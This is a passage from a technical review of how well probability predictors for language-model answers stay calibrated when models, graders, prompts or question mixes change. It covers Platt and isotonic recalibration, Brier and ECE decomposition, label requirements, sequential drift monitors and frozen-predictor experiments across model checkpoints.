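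A change of topic can matter too. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge whether a passage answers a search query. One was Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each of several fixed options without generating text. Its developer, TypeSafe, promises calibrated probabilities, but in the main test, human assessors judged only 66% of the passages that Jev scored above 0.9 to be relevant.

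Zhuang and colleagues fitted a Platt map to 2,257 human judgements from the 2019 edition of a public search evaluation, then applied it unchanged to the 2021 edition, which used a different collection of passages. Jev's Brier score fell from 0.213 to 0.147, and its log loss fell even more, from 1.315 to 0.478. Jev had given probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 to 1,006 of the 2,786 passages and was wrong on 158 of them. The map moved all of those probabilities away from the extremes.

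The same map gave mixed results on four collections from other domains. Jev's Brier score improved on a news collection and very slightly on another, but got worse on an encyclopedia collection and on TREC-COVID, a collection of research papers about COVID-19. Its average Brier score worsened from 0.197 to 0.214. On TREC-COVID, the map worsened the Brier scores of four of the five models tested. Jev's log loss still improved on all four collections, probably because the map corrected its zeros and ones.

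The definition of relevance had also changed. In the 2019 and 2021 data, a passage had to answer the query to count as relevant, while a lower grade was enough in the other four collections. A map fitted to lower Jev's probabilities under the stricter rule could easily lower them too far under the looser one. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the change in topic. A correctness predictor would have the same problem if its operator switched to a more lenient grader.

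Even the wording of the question affects the scale. On the 2021 data, Zhuang and colleagues asked Jev about the same passages using eight wordings, and its raw Brier scores ranged from 0.196 to 0.322. With a separate Platt map for each wording, the scores were within 0.01 of the original question's score. A developer who rewrites a prompt may therefore need a new map even if the model hasn't changed.

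Zhuang and colleagues used the probabilities to choose how many passages to return for each query. Better probabilities improved this choice only modestly, with Platt scaling raising Jev's F1 from 0.618 to 0.638. F1 combines the share of returned passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages that are returned.

### A slope that nobody fitted

Some forecasting systems use Platt's formula with a slope chosen in advance, so they need no labels to fit it. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) included such a map as a baseline for a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. Its slope was the square root of 3 (about 1.73), which turns a forecast of 0.7 into 0.81 and one of 0.9 into 0.98. This would suit a forecaster whose probabilities are too close to 0.5.

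The fixed slope made the forecasts worse, raising their Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of future events. A fixed slope stays the same even when forecasts are already spread widely enough. Fitting the map to past outcomes could have produced a slope of about 1, which would have left the forecasts nearly unchanged.

It also made related forecasts less consistent with each other. For example, if three mutually exclusive outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the slope changes them to 0.50, 0.19 and 0.08, which add up to only 0.77. Yuan and colleagues found that errors of this kind grew by 28% across the test questions. A fitted map can cause the same problem because it changes each probability separately.

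### How many labels Platt scaling needed

Spiess and colleagues also fitted their maps to random subsets of different sizes. Platt scaling sometimes needed more than 64 graded examples to give a positive skill score and a lower ECE, and the results kept improving with hundreds of examples.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. When a score is only weakly related to correctness, errors in estimating the slope and intercept from n labels lower the expected skill score by about 2/n. The loss is 0.04 with 50 labels, 0.01 with 200 and 0.002 with 1,000. The best skill score on line completions without examples in the prompt was 0.09, so a map fitted to 50 labels would lose almost half of it.

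The MMLU experiment doesn't contradict this, because Zellinger and Thomson compared two ways of using the same 50 labels and didn't measure how much additional labels would have helped. For a change of dataset, Xiao and colleagues used about 700 graded answers, but they fitted a spline rather than Platt's curve.

### Platt scaling against isotonic regression

Spiess and colleagues didn't try isotonic regression, because they expected it to overfit on datasets with only a few hundred examples. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, compared the two maps on 4,974 questions about future events. The scores were forecasts from prediction markets, groups of human forecasters and statistical models, not from language models. They fitted each map only to questions whose outcomes were known when the new forecast was made.

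The Brier score was 0.0756 with isotonic regression and 0.0757 with Platt scaling. Before rounding, the difference was 0.00017, about a sixth of the 0.001 that Tiwari and colleagues treat as the smallest gain of practical interest in another comparison. These scores are averages over all the questions, so they could hide a larger difference early on, when isotonic regression had few known outcomes to fit.

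Hayes and colleagues recalibrated the confidence that language models stated. On graded answers, Platt scaling and isotonic regression also had nearly the same Brier score, but isotonic regression had the lower ECE. Models tend to state the same few round numbers, such as 90% or 95%. With enough answers at each number, isotonic regression can map each one to its observed accuracy, while Platt scaling has to fit a single smooth curve to all of them.

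## How to read a change in Brier score or calibration error

When a developer updates the target model, the Brier score of an unchanged predictor can improve while its calibration error gets worse. Suppose the old model in the 100-answer example got 60 answers right, the new one gets 82 right, and the predictor assigns the new model's answers the same probabilities as before.

| Predicted probability | Answers | Correct before | Correct after | Share correct after | Added to reliability | Added to resolution |
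|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.0018 | 0.0098 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.0120 | 0.0001 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.0080 | 0.0205 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 82 | 0.82 | 0.0218 | 0.0304 |

The measures now disagree about whether the predictor has become better or worse.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.201 | 0.139 |
| Reliability | 0.0085 | 0.0218 |
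| Resolution | 0.0475 | 0.0304 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2400 | 0.1476 |
| Skill score | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| ECE | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The Brier score improved only because its uncertainty term fell by 0.0924. This term depends only on the base rate, and correctness labels vary less when the model gets 82% of answers right than when it gets 60% right. The other two terms made the score worse, as reliability rose by 0.0133 and resolution fell by 0.0171. The skill score, which compares the predictor with a constant forecast of the new base rate, fell from 0.16 to 0.06.

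Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, so it tends to shrink as the base rate approaches 1. Resolution was 20% of uncertainty before the update and 21% after, so its fall doesn't mean that the predictor separates right from wrong answers less well.

ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error, so it helps to report the average prediction minus the accuracy alongside it. The predictions were 9 percentage points too high on average before the update and are now 13 points too low. A smaller improvement, to 45, 18 and 6 correct answers, would have brought the ECE to exactly 0 with no change to the predictor. Instead, the predictor is now too cautious. A system that accepts only answers with a predicted probability of at least 0.8 would still send the 30 answers at 0.6 to reviewers, although 80% of them are now correct.

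### Causes of a change and the traces they leave

A Platt fit to the predictor's logits gives more information about why a score changed than any single score does. If the predictor is calibrated, the fit has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The 100 answers gave an intercept of −0.37 and a slope of 0.81 before the update, and 0.92 and 1.05 after it. If the two sets of labels are independent, the intercept rose by about three standard errors and the slope by less than one. The data are so far consistent with a gain in ability that raises the log-odds that each answer is correct by the same amount, as in item response theory. The higher AUROC could be due to chance, because only 18 of the new answers are wrong.

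A different mix of questions can change these metrics even when neither model has changed. Suppose users of the original system start asking harder questions, so the predictor now assigns a probability of 0.9 to 20 answers, 0.6 to 40 and 0.3 to 40. If the accuracy at each level is still 0.80, 0.50 and 0.25, the Brier score worsens from 0.201 to 0.214, while the ECE improves from 0.09 to 0.08. AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.72. The true relation between predicted probability and accuracy is the same, so a correctly specified recalibration map would not need to change. But if the new questions come from a topic that the features don't capture, accuracy at a given predicted probability can change too, and the intercept, slope and ranking may all change.

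Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, measured how much AUROC can vary without a change in slope, using a model that predicts which US mortgage borrowers will repay early. Xu kept each month's actual loans and number of early repayments, held the slope relating scores to early repayment fixed, and repeatedly simulated which borrowers repaid early. For a model retrained every year, these simulations reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in AUROC from 2004 to 2015 (95% interval 57% to 100%). Most of the variation therefore didn't require any change in how strongly the scores were related to early repayment. A fall in AUROC after an update is weak evidence of a worse predictor unless the questions before and after are comparable.

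A change in the scale of the log-probabilities, which training can cause, mainly affects the slope. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on human preferences harms the calibration of language models that were previously well calibrated.

The second study, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment* (2026), finds that a model's confidence is systematically inflated after such training, even where its answers match the original model's. Both studies compare a model with an earlier stage of its own training, not one commercial release with the next.

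Suppose a predictor uses only the mean log-probability x, with the logit 2 + 3x, and an update halves every x without changing which answers are correct. An answer whose x was −1 now has an x of −0.5, so its logit rises from −1 to 0.5 and its predicted probability from 0.27 to 0.62. A correction with a slope of 2 and an intercept of −2 restores the old logit. The ranking stays the same because there is only one feature. In a predictor with several features, halving one of them changes its influence relative to the others, which can reorder the answers.

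Changing the grader can improve the scores even if the answers stay the same. If a new grader accepts 20% of the wrong answers in the original example, the numbers marked correct rise from 40, 15 and 5 to 42, 18 and 8. The Brier score improves from 0.201 to 0.191 and the ECE from 0.09 to 0.05. The intercept rises, and the slope falls because the lowest group has the largest share of wrong answers.

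Changes in grading can be large. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that choices such as prompt wording or the labelling model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Their models labelled business texts, so the effect on graded answers may differ in size.

| Cause | Intercept | Slope | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different question mix, same accuracy at each score | Unchanged | Unchanged | AUROC can change |
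| New topic that the features miss | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| More able model, equal gain in log-odds | Rises | Unchanged | Order unchanged, AUROC can change |
| Log-probabilities closer to 0, one feature | Falls in the example | Rises | Unchanged |
| Grader that accepts some wrong answers | Rises | Falls | AUROC falls in the example |

These patterns narrow down the possible causes but don't identify them. A more capable model and a more lenient grader both raise the intercept, and with a few hundred labels the difference in slope may be too small to detect. Grading the same stored answers with the old and new graders separates the two causes, because the target model's answers don't change.

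### Comparing models with different accuracy

Accuracy also distorts comparisons between two models' calibration. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, studied the confidence of language models in their own answers, but the same arithmetic applies to a separate predictor. If every answer gets the confidence q and a share a of the answers is correct, then

Brier = q² + a(1 − 2q)

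ECE = |a − q|

If q stays at 0.9, raising the accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17 and the ECE from 0.3 to 0.1, though the confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. Higher accuracy lowers the ECE only while the predictions are too high, which is why the ECE rose in the updated 100-answer example.

Yang and colleagues propose three controls, which they call accuracy-controlled evaluation, or ACE:

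- Instance-aligned comparison uses only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- Distribution-aligned comparison keeps all the answers but weights them so that both models have the same accuracy.
- Candidate-aligned comparison has both models rate the same pool of answers, including each other's.

Yang and colleagues applied these controls to eight pairs of open-model configurations on five datasets. Some pairs compared a small model with a large one, and others compared the same model with more and less reasoning. With three ways of measuring confidence, two calibration measures and three controls, there were 720 comparisons. In 265 of them, the configuration that had looked better calibrated looked worse after the control. When they resampled the questions, 122 of the 265 reversals persisted in at least 95% of the samples. Reversals were much less common when the two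 accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points.

On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-72B answered 72% of the questions correctly and the 7-billion-parameter version 41%. The larger model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.33 for the smaller one. Weighting the results to match the smaller model's accuracy raised the larger model's ECE to 0.40. On the questions where both models were right or both were wrong, their ECEs were almost equal, at 0.28 and 0.27.

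In the 100-answer example, the same weighting lowers the new model's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.60 by giving each correct answer a weight of 0.60/0.82, or 0.73, and each wrong one a weight of 0.40/0.18, or 2.22. The weighted ECE is 0.03 and the weighted Brier score is 0.17, both better than before the update. This suggests that the scores of right and wrong answers have not deteriorated. But the developer's users actually get correct answers 82% of the time, and for them the probabilities are still 13 points too low.

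Weighting can also penalise a calibrated predictor. If a model gets 80% of its answers right and the predictor assigns 0.8 to all of them, the ECE is 0. If the answers are then weighted so that accuracy is 60%, the same predictions have an ECE of 0.2. The controls are therefore useful for investigating why two calibration scores differ, but deciding whether to trust the probabilities requires the unweighted figures.

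### How many labels a comparison needs

Many apparent changes are sampling noise. If the true accuracy in a bin is 90%, the observed accuracy has a standard error of 0.03 with 100 answers and 0.015 with 400, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. The difference between two such measurements from different periods has a standard error about 1.4 times larger, because both contain noise.

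In the updated example, no single bin gives strong evidence. The gap at 0.9 is 1.4 times the standard error expected from a calibrated predictor, and the gaps at 0.6 and 0.3 are about twice their standard errors. The total gives much stronger evidence, because a calibrated predictor would average 69 correct answers with a standard error of 4, and the observed 82 is more than three standard errors higher. A developer can detect a general shift with far fewer labels than measuring each bin requires.

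Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, calculates how many labels it takes to estimate the ECE itself. With m labels and a target model that is wrong on a share ε of answers, the smallest achievable error in the worst case is of the order

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

The constant L limits how quickly the calibration gap can change with the predicted probability. If L is 1, the gaps at two probabilities that are 0.01 apart can differ by at most 0.01.

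With B bins, errors that cancel inside a bin can hide up to L/B of the calibration error, while chance adds about √(εB/m). More bins reduce the first error and increase the second, and setting the two equal gives the formula. Wang proves that no other method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. The proof assumes that the gap changes smoothly, the predictions cluster near 1 − ε and the labels are independent.

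Estimating the ECE to within a tolerance δ takes about Lε/δ³ labels, where ε is the error rate, so halving δ requires eight times as many. In Wang's medical scenario, L is 1, ε is 5% and δ is 0.02, which gives 6,250 labels. Wang also assumes that the ECE drifts by 0.01 a month. The drift reaches the tolerance after two months and the estimate is then out of date, so the system needs about 3,100 new labels a month.

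That figure is only a rough guide, because the inputs are assumptions rather than measurements from a medical system, and the calculation sets an unknown constant factor to 1. Wang estimated L at 1.4 to 2.5 for three models on MMLU, and using those values would raise the requirement proportionally.

More accurate target models require more labels if the tolerance has to shrink with the error rate. A tolerance of two percentage points is of little use for a model that is wrong only 1% of the time. If the tolerance is half the error rate and L is 1, the formula gives 200 labels at an error rate of 20%, 3,200 at 5% and 80,000 at 1%.

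Simpler checks need fewer labels. If a predictor assigns 0.95 to every answer and the true accuracy falls to 0.93, a standard test of the average has an 80% chance of detecting the change with about 1,000 labels. Wang also shows that when the miscalibration has a known form, such as a wrong temperature, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels instead of the cube root. For monthly monitoring, checking the intercept and slope is therefore usually more practical than estimating the ECE, although it can miss miscalibration confined to a narrow range of probabilities.

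### Testing repeatedly without false alarms

A developer who tests calibration every week will eventually get a false alarm. With 52 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 0.93, even if nothing changes. Dividing the 5% among the 52 tests keeps that probability below 5%. But a gap must then exceed about 3.3 standard errors, instead of 2, to count as significant, and the guarantee covers only those 52 tests.

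*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends e-values for continuous monitoring, because ordinary p-values require a sample size fixed in advance. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. It works like the payoff from a one-unit bet at fair or unfavourable odds. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and keeps reinvesting in such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A monitor that sounds an alarm when the running product of e-values reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false one, however often the developer checks it.

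Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, builds such a monitor, called PITMonitor, for models that predict a full probability distribution for a number:

1. When the outcome arrives, the monitor computes the probability that the model had assigned to values no higher than that outcome. This number is the probability integral transform, or PIT. If the model is calibrated, the PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1.
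2. The monitor ranks the new PIT among all the earlier ones and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1, with a little randomness added. As long as the distribution of PITs is stable, these rank values also spread evenly.
3. It bets that the next rank value will fall where earlier ones were most common. With 100 equal bins, a bin that holds 2% of the earlier values pays 2, and one that holds 0.5% pays 0.5. These payoffs are the e-values.
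4. It multiplies the e-values from every possible starting time and takes a weighted sum of the products, since nobody knows in advance when a change will occur.
5. It sounds an alarm when the sum reaches 20.

The guarantee holds if the PITs are independent and have the same distribution when there is no change. They don't have to be evenly spread, so a predictor that has always been overconfident by the same amount won't trigger an alarm.

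Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 simulated data streams, with a neural network that predicted a normal distribution for each outcome. Each stream had 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after. The monitor gave a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the data and spread. ADWIN, an older method without a guarantee for the whole stream, did better on this test, with 0.9% false alarms and delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases for the same three kinds of change.

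The experiment doesn't show how well PITMonitor would work for a correctness predictor, whose outcomes are only right or wrong. The monitor's first step would need extra randomness. For example, if an answer has a predicted probability of 0.9, the monitor could draw a number between 0 and 0.1 if the answer is wrong and between 0.1 and 1 if it is correct. If the predictor was already miscalibrated, a change in the mix of questions alone could cause an alarm. The monitor also reacts to improvements in calibration, and it becomes less sensitive after a long stable period.

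Xu's monitor is designed for yes-or-no outcomes and tests the slope separately from the intercept. It takes the number of positive outcomes each month as given and uses only which cases were positive. Suppose exactly one of two answers is correct, and their predicted probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. If the slope is 1, the odds are 21 to 1 that the first answer is the correct one. If the slope is 0.5, they are only 4.6 to 1. Changing the intercept doesn't affect these odds, because it multiplies the odds of each answer being correct by the same factor.

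Xu applied the method to US mortgages from January 2016 to August 2025, using one model frozen in 2015 and another retrained every year. A separate intercept monitor raised an alarm for both models in January 2018. The main slope test, which has the 5% guarantee, never raised one. A more sensitive rule, which allows more false alarms, signalled a fall in the frozen model's slope in April 2018. If the method were applied to a correctness predictor, the answers would need to be independent given their scores, so several answers to one question could cause false alarms.

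When reviewers take weeks to grade an answer, the late labels may make it invalid to simply multiply e-values. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that this problem arises when forecasts look several periods ahead. The available corrections change the stopping rule or dampen the e-values, and dampening makes changes harder to detect.

### Fixed audit questions and fresh traffic

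A fixed audit set is a collection of questions with known answers that the developer keeps out of the predictor's training data. After each update to the target model, the new version answers the same questions and the same grader marks the answers. Any change beyond the randomness of generation therefore comes from the target model.

Using the same questions before and after an update also reduces noise. If the update corrects 30 answers out of 1,000 and makes 20 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by one percentage point with a standard error of 0.7 points. With a different sample of 1,000 questions each time and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error would be 1.8 points.

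An audit set can't detect a change in what users ask. Its questions may also leak into the training data of later models, or become so easy that few wrong answers remain. A graded sample of fresh traffic avoids these problems and shows how accurate the probabilities are for current users, but it can't separate the possible causes of a change. The sample must also cover the whole range of scores, because if reviewers grade only the answers the system withheld, the labels contain no information about the ones it accepted.

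The two samples are most useful together. If accuracy rises by 22 points on the audit set but only 15 in fresh traffic, harder questions in the fresh traffic are a likely reason. Running the old model on some of those questions, while it is still available, would test this explanation.

Developers can also check for a model change without labels. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly request a single token and compare its average log-probability over time. Their test detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning and cost about a thousandth as much as existing methods. It works only with interfaces that return log-probabilities. It can't show whether the predictor is still calibrated, but developers can use it to decide when to run the audit set again.

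## Experiments with frozen predictors after the language model has changed

Researchers can measure calibration drift directly by leaving a predictor unchanged, updating the target model and grading the new model's answers. Most who have done this used open models, because some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Users of commercial models see only the finished releases.

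### What is known about commercial models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's calibration before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained text predictor into an assistant. On a subset of MMLU, the ECE of the model's own answer probabilities rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Customers used only the post-trained version, so the comparison doesn't cover a change between releases.

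*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) also found that open instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than their base models, with or without a chat format. The instruction-tuned models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when the user supplied it.

The effect on calibration depends on the kind of training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised one measure of Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362 on competition mathematics. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning can restore calibration. Changing the training recipe between releases could therefore shift the scale of the token probabilities in either direction.

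A commercial model's accuracy can also change quickly. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. A predictor that saw only the question and was calibrated on GPT-4's March answers would have overestimated its June accuracy on these questions by 33 percentage points. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code. A grader that ran the raw output would have recorded failures even where the code was sound.

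No published study seems to follow one frozen correctness predictor through a long series of commercial releases. The transfer tests by Pedapati and colleagues compared different models rather than successive releases, and they measured only ranking.

### Right answers that become wrong

An update can raise a model's accuracy and still make it fail on some questions it used to answer correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies these reversals in five pairs of successive open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, depending on the pair.

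The first test used only questions that the old model had answered correctly, and the task was to predict which ones the new model would get wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence in its answer predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. But a user rarely knows which old answers were right. On all the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because the new model's confidence is also low on questions that both models get wrong.

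The old model's confidence predicted reversals less reliably. On MMLU-Pro, reversals were concentrated among answers in which the old model had low confidence, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the AUROCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.64. A predictor that has learned which problems were hard for the old model may therefore miss many of the errors that an update introduces into code. The HumanEval figures are rough, since each pair of models had only 10 to 17 reversals.

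For code and harder mathematics, adding a measure of how differently the two models scored the same text often helped, though no measure worked for every update. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the best of three examples, accuracy on HumanEval rose by 1.8 points, or three problems. This approach also loses some answers that only the new model gets right.

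### Testing a predictor on the questions that changed

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested whether a predictor can follow a model's changing knowledge without new labels, which they call persistent calibration. They used pre-training checkpoints of three open models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Marin with 8 billion. For Olmo, they fitted predictors to checkpoints from the first 30% of pre-training and tested them on four checkpoints from 40% to 100%. For Marin, they fitted predictors to the first three available checkpoints and tested them on the last three. The questions came from TriviaQA and the quiz show Jeopardy, and each set had about 5,000 for fitting and 5,000 for testing.

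Their predictor is an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to make the model rate its confidence in an answer from 0 to 9. They froze the adapter and attached it to later checkpoints of the model, whose own weights had changed. They compared it with self-consistency, which needs no labels. Self-consistency is the total probability that the checkpoint gives to its answer, including different wordings with the same meaning. As a reference, they also trained new adapters on the later checkpoints.

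For each pair of later checkpoints, Wang and colleagues then collected the questions that only one of the two had answered correctly into a "knowledge contrast set". Between the 40% and 100% checkpoints of the smaller Olmo model, 527 of the 4,960 TriviaQA answers went from wrong to right and 226 went from right to wrong, giving a set of 753 questions.

The table gives the AUROC on all questions, then on the changed ones.

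| Questions and target model | Self-consistency | Frozen adapter | Adapter trained on later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Olmo 3 7B | 0.884 / 0.733 | 0.880 / 0.748 | 0.890 / 0.795 |
| TriviaQA, Marin 8B | 0.897 / 0.823 | 0.834 / 0.806 | 0.901 / 0.840 |
| TriviaQA, Olmo 3 32B | 0.903 / 0.808 | 0.860 / 0.688 | 0.898 / 0.827 |
| Jeopardy, Olmo 3 7B | 0.873 / 0.741 | 0.871 / 0.821 | 0.888 / 0.855 |
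| Jeopardy, Marin 8B | 0.886 / 0.760 | 0.834 / 0.759 | 0.890 / 0.825 |
| Jeopardy, Olmo 3 32B | 0.893 / 0.754 | 0.860 / 0.757 | 0.894 / 0.840 |

For Marin on Jeopardy, self-consistency scored nearly as high as the newly trained adapter overall (0.886 versus 0.890), but much lower on the changed questions (0.760 versus 0.825).

Even 0.760 is only slightly above the 0.735 that a rule always favouring the later checkpoint scores on the same questions. That rule scores well because most changes between checkpoints are improvements. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how often the right answer got the higher probability, weighting improvements and reversals equally. By this measure, self-consistency was right about 67% of the time and the newly trained adapter about 73%, where guessing would give 50%.

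### Why reused probabilities score exactly 0.5

Wang and colleagues also tested a very simple frozen predictor, which reused an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answer to each question as the probability that later checkpoints' answers were correct. On TriviaQA, its overall AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.85, but its AUROC on the changed questions was exactly 0.5.

Each changed question contributes one right answer and one wrong answer, and copying gives both the same probability. If the copied probabilities for two such questions are 0.9 and 0.4, the two right answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and so do the two wrong answers. Of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher probability in one, the lower in another, and the same probability in the other two, so the AUROC is 0.5. It is still 0.5 with more questions, because every pair in the correct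 order has a counterpart in the wrong order.

The overall AUROC stays high because the checkpoints mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, as did the models that Ashuach and colleagues compared. A frozen question-only predictor gives each question the same score before and after an update, so it too could keep an AUROC above 0.8 and still be unable to tell which version of the model was right when only one was.

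Measuring calibration on the changed questions requires an adjustment, because exactly one of the two answers is right. If the checkpoints' answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the adjusted probability for the first is

p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁))

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.86 and 0.14, and equal probabilities become 0.5 each. The formula treats the two outcomes as independent before conditioning on a difference between them. Outcomes from related checkpoints aren't independent, but a formula fitted to the data led to the same conclusions.

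### Calibration on later checkpoints

The frozen adapters' calibration varied more than their ranking. The ECE below covers all the test questions.

| Questions and target model | Frozen adapter | Adapter trained on later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Olmo 3 7B | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| TriviaQA, Marin 8B | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| TriviaQA, Olmo 3 32B | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| Jeopardy, Olmo 3 7B | 0.038 | 0.020 |
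| Jeopardy, Marin 8B | 0.129 | 0.027 |
| Jeopardy, Olmo 3 32B | 0.063 | 0.029 |

For Marin on Jeopardy, the frozen adapter's Brier score was 0.124, compared with 0.088 for the new adapter. The later Marin checkpoints answered about 84% of the questions correctly, so a constant forecast of that rate would score 0.133. The frozen adapter's skill score was therefore only about 0.07, compared with 0.34 for the new adapter, although the frozen adapter's AUROC was still 0.83.

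Self-consistency held up better on later checkpoints. Wang and colleagues fitted an isotonic map to its scores on the early checkpoints and applied it to the later ones. The ECE was below 0.03 for all three models on both sets of questions, but the map didn't improve the AUROC on changed questions. All these checkpoints come from pre-training, so the result doesn't show whether an old map would still work after a round of reinforcement learning.

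Even the newly trained adapters did worse when the subject changed. Wang and colleagues applied adapters trained on TriviaQA to BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. For the smaller Olmo model, the frozen and new adapters both had an overall AUROC of 0.805, so TriviaQA labels from the current model were of little help on biomedical questions.

### Training on several checkpoints

An adapter trained on one checkpoint may rely on features that exist only in that checkpoint. Training one adapter on several early checkpoints, as in the results above, favors features that the checkpoints share. Compared with training on a single early checkpoint, this raised the AUROC for Marin's changed questions from 0.642 to 0.806 on TriviaQA and from 0.562 to 0.759 on Jeopardy. It made little difference for the smaller Olmo model on TriviaQA, where the figures were 0.750 and 0.748.

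The gain for Marin on TriviaQA comes almost entirely from learning that later checkpoints are generally better. With improvements and reversals weighted equally, the right answer got the higher probability about 61% of the time with either kind of training. On Jeopardy, that share rose from 62% to 70%, so the adapter also became better at identifying the right answer there.

Testing a predictor on the current model is not enough, because two predictors can perform equally well on that model and behave quite differently after an update. Wang and colleagues showed this in a further experiment, in which they trained adapters with true labels for one checkpoint and random labels for the next. The adapters did as well as before on the first checkpoint but generally very badly on the second.

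### Updates work better than rollbacks

Adapters transferred much better to later checkpoints than to earlier ones. On TriviaQA, an adapter trained when the smaller Olmo model was 10% of the way through pre-training had an AUROC of 0.860 on that checkpoint and 0.870 on the final one. An adapter trained on the final checkpoint scored 0.885 there but only 0.671 on the 10% checkpoint.

Wang and colleagues suggest that useful internal features tend to persist once a model has developed them. An early adapter can use only features that already exist, most of which survive, whereas a late adapter may depend on features that the earlier model lacks. They ran this comparison with one random seed per adapter, but found the same pattern on Jeopardy. A developer who rolls back a faulty update should probably roll back the predictor too.

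### A fixed external predictor falls behind

Wang and colleagues tested a text-only predictor that Xiao and colleagues had built from Qwen3-8B. It doesn't depend on the target model's internal features, which could make it safer across updates. On TriviaQA's changed questions, it did slightly better than the newly trained adapter when the target was the smaller Olmo model, but much worse for the two more accurate targets.

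| Target model | External predictor | Adapter trained on later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.808 | 0.795 |
| Marin 8B | 0.704 | 0.840 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.727 | 0.827 |

Qwen3-8B itself correctly answered fewer of the changed questions for Marin and the larger Olmo model. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fixed external predictor can't keep up as the target model improves.

But the AUROCs exaggerate the gap between the adapter and the external predictor. The adapter works inside each checkpoint, so it can learn that later checkpoints are usually right, while the external predictor receives only the question and the answer. When improvements and reversals were weighted equally, the external predictor favoured the right answer 64% of the time for Marin, and the adapter did so 67% of the time. For the larger Olmo model, the figures were 67% for the external predictor and 69% for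 the adapter.

An old checkpoint can also serve as an external judge. For Marin on Jeopardy, an early checkpoint with its own adapter judged the later checkpoints' answers with an AUROC of 0.843 on the changed questions, compared with 0.825 for the adapter trained on the later checkpoints. Different checkpoints tend to make different mistakes, so a third one will often score the right answer higher, even if it would have answered incorrectly itself. A good score on changed questions therefore doesn't prove that a predictor has detected the current model's knowledge.

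### Probes that track a model during training

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) used frozen probes to save developers from running full benchmarks on every checkpoint. Their main probe is a small neural network that takes in the hidden states from all layers while the model processes the question. Before the model generates any answers, the probe predicts what share of its sampled answers will be correct.

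The probe's ranking of answers worsened only slightly as the language model trained further. A probe trained on the Olmo 3 7B checkpoint at 200,000 steps had an average AUROC across six benchmarks of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one, at about 1.4 million steps. The average AUROC of a second design, which adjusted the model's weights with an adapter, fell from 0.674 to 0.568.

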